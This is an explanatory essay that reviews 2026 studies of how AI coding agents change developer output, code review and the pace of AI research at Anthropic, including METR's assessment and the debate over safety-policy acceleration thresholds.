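METR's rejection rate should not be applied directly to the November pilot, because people worked alongside the models there and could correct their mistakes. But a short runtime does not show whether a colleague could understand the script or safely change it later. If both groups' code needed two more hours of cleanup before a team would use it, the total times would be ten hours with Opus 4.6 and 6.4 with Fable 5, and the speedup would fall from 1.8 to about 1.6. The speedup would be smaller still if the Fable 5 group's code needed more cleanup than the Opus 4.6 group's.

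## From faster coding to more output in companies and AI labs

Suppose a team's developers write 40 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time to check 50. AI then doubles the number written to 80. If the reviewers keep to their old standards, the team merges 50 a week, 25% more than before, and the backlog grows by 30 a week. The team could merge more by moving people from writing to reviewing, or by reviewing less carefully, but faster writing alone won't double what it merges. Testing and decisions about what to build can hold up work in the same way.

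METR's trials timed developers' own work on each task, so they could not show how much more finished software a company gets from AI. Several studies in 2026 tried to measure this using companies' records.

### Companies that adopted AI at different times

Chen and Stratton studied 718 companies using data from Jellyfish, a firm whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data include about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

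They estimated AI's effect using *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change at companies without AI from the change at companies that have adopted it. If one company goes from 100 pull requests a week to 130 after adopting a tool, while a similar company without the tool goes from 100 to 108, the estimated effect is 22 pull requests a week. Companies adopted AI at different times (a *staggered* design), so those that had not yet adopted it could serve as a comparison for those that had.

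This works if the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because when a company adopts AI depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and small pilots take. These delays probably have little to do with how fast the company is growing. But the method would overstate AI's effect if companies tended to make other improvements at the same time as they adopted it.

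After companies adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. AI assistants, such as autocomplete and chatbots, had smaller effects of 12% and 5%, neither statistically significant.

Finished work rose less than code did. Chen and Stratton counted the issues that companies resolved in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and the larger projects that Jira calls "epics". Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Longer issues could have hidden a gain, but the issues did not seem to have become longer. Employees who don't use a tool their company has adopted dilute the effects on code and on finished work alike, so they cannot easily explain the gap.

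Reviews took longer and revisions became more frequent after adoption, which suggests that the extra code was held up in review. Some of that code may also have been worth little. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers.

### A company that set out to double its output

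In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

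Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They estimated what would have happened anyway from coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. The result depends a good deal on how they made this comparison.

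| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Developers before and after adopting AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
| The same, but compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.46 times |
| Average over all months of AI use, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.22 times |
| Compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

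He and his colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest figures are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They may be too low, because their methods assume the company's rapid growth in early 2026 would have happened without AI. But 1.46 could be too high, because about three quarters of that gain comes from a link between developers' output and how much AI-written code they had accumulated, and productive developers accumulate more of it. The study is good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

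People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Features and bug fixes also increased more than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the line counts in METR's first trial suggest that longer changes don't necessarily contain more useful work.

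Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase is not statistically significant. This fits METR's suspicion that the age and size of the projects contributed to the slowdown in its first trial, although the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39%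 to 21%.

Chen and Stratton found longer reviews with more comments, whereas this company reviewed less thoroughly and kept merging. This let output rise, at least by the company's own measure, but may have let more faults through. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because developers can't revert faults they haven't found, and correct code can still be hard to maintain.

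AI developers' public code shows a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%, so the decline also affected code not openly written with AI, although some people may have used AI on that code without leaving a trace.

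### From code to releases

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in projects and releases to the work that people still do after the code is written.

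The downloads probably need another explanation, since a company's human reviewers cannot hold back an app that is already in the store. People have limited use for new apps, and nobody may have bothered to build some of these by hand. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses the result to argue that the number of new apps can surge while what customers use changes little. Time savings can therefore overstate the value gained across a whole market, as they can for one programmer.

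How well these results support causal claims depends on who decided when people used AI. In METR's trials, this was decided at random, which supports causal claims about the tasks developers submitted and finished. Chen and Stratton must also assume that companies that adopted AI and companies that didn't would otherwise have followed similar paths. He and colleagues must make a similar assumption about individual developers, which is harder to defend because someone who starts using AI may also decide to work differently in the same month.

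Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is much less reliable. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already producing far more than their colleagues before they had AI. Demirer and colleagues compared users with non-users, so their estimates depend on how well they adjusted for such differences. The fall from 180% to 30% is more robust than either figure, because keen developers would probably have had more releases as well as more code even without AI.

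### From eight times as much code to researcher uplift

AI companies have published similar figures about themselves, usually without a comparison group. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known one, an eightfold increase in merged code per day compared with 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

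In a July 2026 post, Kwa argued that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good as the old, and researchers divide their time sensibly, coding agents have probably more than doubled the value of what an Anthropic researcher produces. Kwa calls this increase *researcher uplift*. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including thinking and meetings. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree with it.

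The calculation uses a standard economic model in which research requires both code and other work:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

- U is researcher uplift.
- β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable.
- g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding with AI. The model assumes that AI does not speed up anything else.
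- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which here describes how easily more code can make up for less of the other work.

Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast, so g is 8. If code is a poor substitute for other work, with σ = 0.5, then 8^(−0.5) is about 0.354 and

U = [0.5 × 0.354 + 0.5]^(−2) = 0.677^(−2) ≈ 2.2

If code is a good substitute, with σ = 2, then

U = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where the exponent would be 1/0, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches g^β, which here is √8, or about 2.83.

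An eightfold coding speedup could therefore mean an uplift of anywhere from about 2 to 4.5. Anthropic instead reported an eightfold increase in the code people produced, which depends on both how fast they code and how much of their time they spend coding. Kwa calls this increase M and shows that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting M to 8 gives a different g for each σ but nearly the same uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
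|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers who can code faster soon need more of that other work, so they spend less of their time coding. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, and they gain mainly from the time that faster coding frees. When code substitutes easily for other work, they spend more of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code.

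The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa held at 0.5 for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, the uplift at σ = 1 would be the cube root of 8, or 2. A smaller share would give a lower uplift.

### Objections to the estimate

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than important code, such as code that an expensive experiment depends on. Kwa also calculated the uplift assuming a much smaller speedup for important code, and it fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

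AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that it writes 1.83 times as many, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 times and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that rise, newer models would have to be much wordier than the ones just before them.

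METR's Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too much on a single measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's researchers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. With half their time spent coding, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also wanted to know more about who counts as a contributor, since a change in that group could raise or lower the average without anybody's output changing.

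A deeper problem is the assumption that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If code and other work were needed in a fixed proportion, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could never usefully produce more than twice as much code, however fast AI made them. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the proportion cannot be that strict. But the increase could also mean that researchers are writing a lot of code their research does not need, because coding has become easy or enjoyable. Records of how researchers spend their time would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic has not published any.

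If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything other than coding, the estimated uplift at σ = 1 rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa judges that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5.

Even so, research would not go 2.5 times as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests that the speed of progress is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This helps reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace. That month, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four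 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied the pace of research from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

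METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 measures how much faster the models are improving, and the productivity of Anthropic's researchers may have risen by a larger or smaller factor.

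The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

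Outsiders would have trouble repeating the calculation, because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

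METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what limits its research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Review has become such a bottleneck in ordinary software companies, but readers cannot check why METR thinks Anthropic will avoid one.

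METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's direct access makes its judgement more valuable than an outsider's estimate, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

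### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so most of AI's effect must come from helping people.

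However, companies also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power as AI made its researchers faster. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both research labour and the computing power for experiments doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, so labour explains a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%.

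This is partly a disagreement about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still an indirect cause. But the difference between the two accounts matters in practice, because if progress depends heavily on computing power for experiments, limiting that power would slow progress even while AI keeps getting better at research. Tadepalli favours this kind of regulation.

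In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search has to go about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. The search also depends on experiments, so Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She suggests about ten times for late 2026, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

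The tenfold estimate is far above Kwa's 2.5. Kwa was estimating the effect of coding agents alone, several months earlier, and most of the difference comes from the assumptions behind the two estimates. Suppose that computing power and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. If overall progress is now twice as fast and only the methods have sped up, methods must be improving three times as fast, which by Cotra's rule means researchers are working nine times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other developers' models, the same calculation gives 1.8 for methods and about 3.2 for researchers. More computing power for experiments would lower both figures for researchers.

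Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models. That agrees with her estimate, but METR's research gives good reason not to rely on such reports.

The exact figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in computing power or other resources. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below 2, that this was more likely too high than too low, and that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from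 one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company already has. If Tadepalli is right about the computing power used for experiments, the pace may have doubled without AI clearly being the reason, which the threshold requires.
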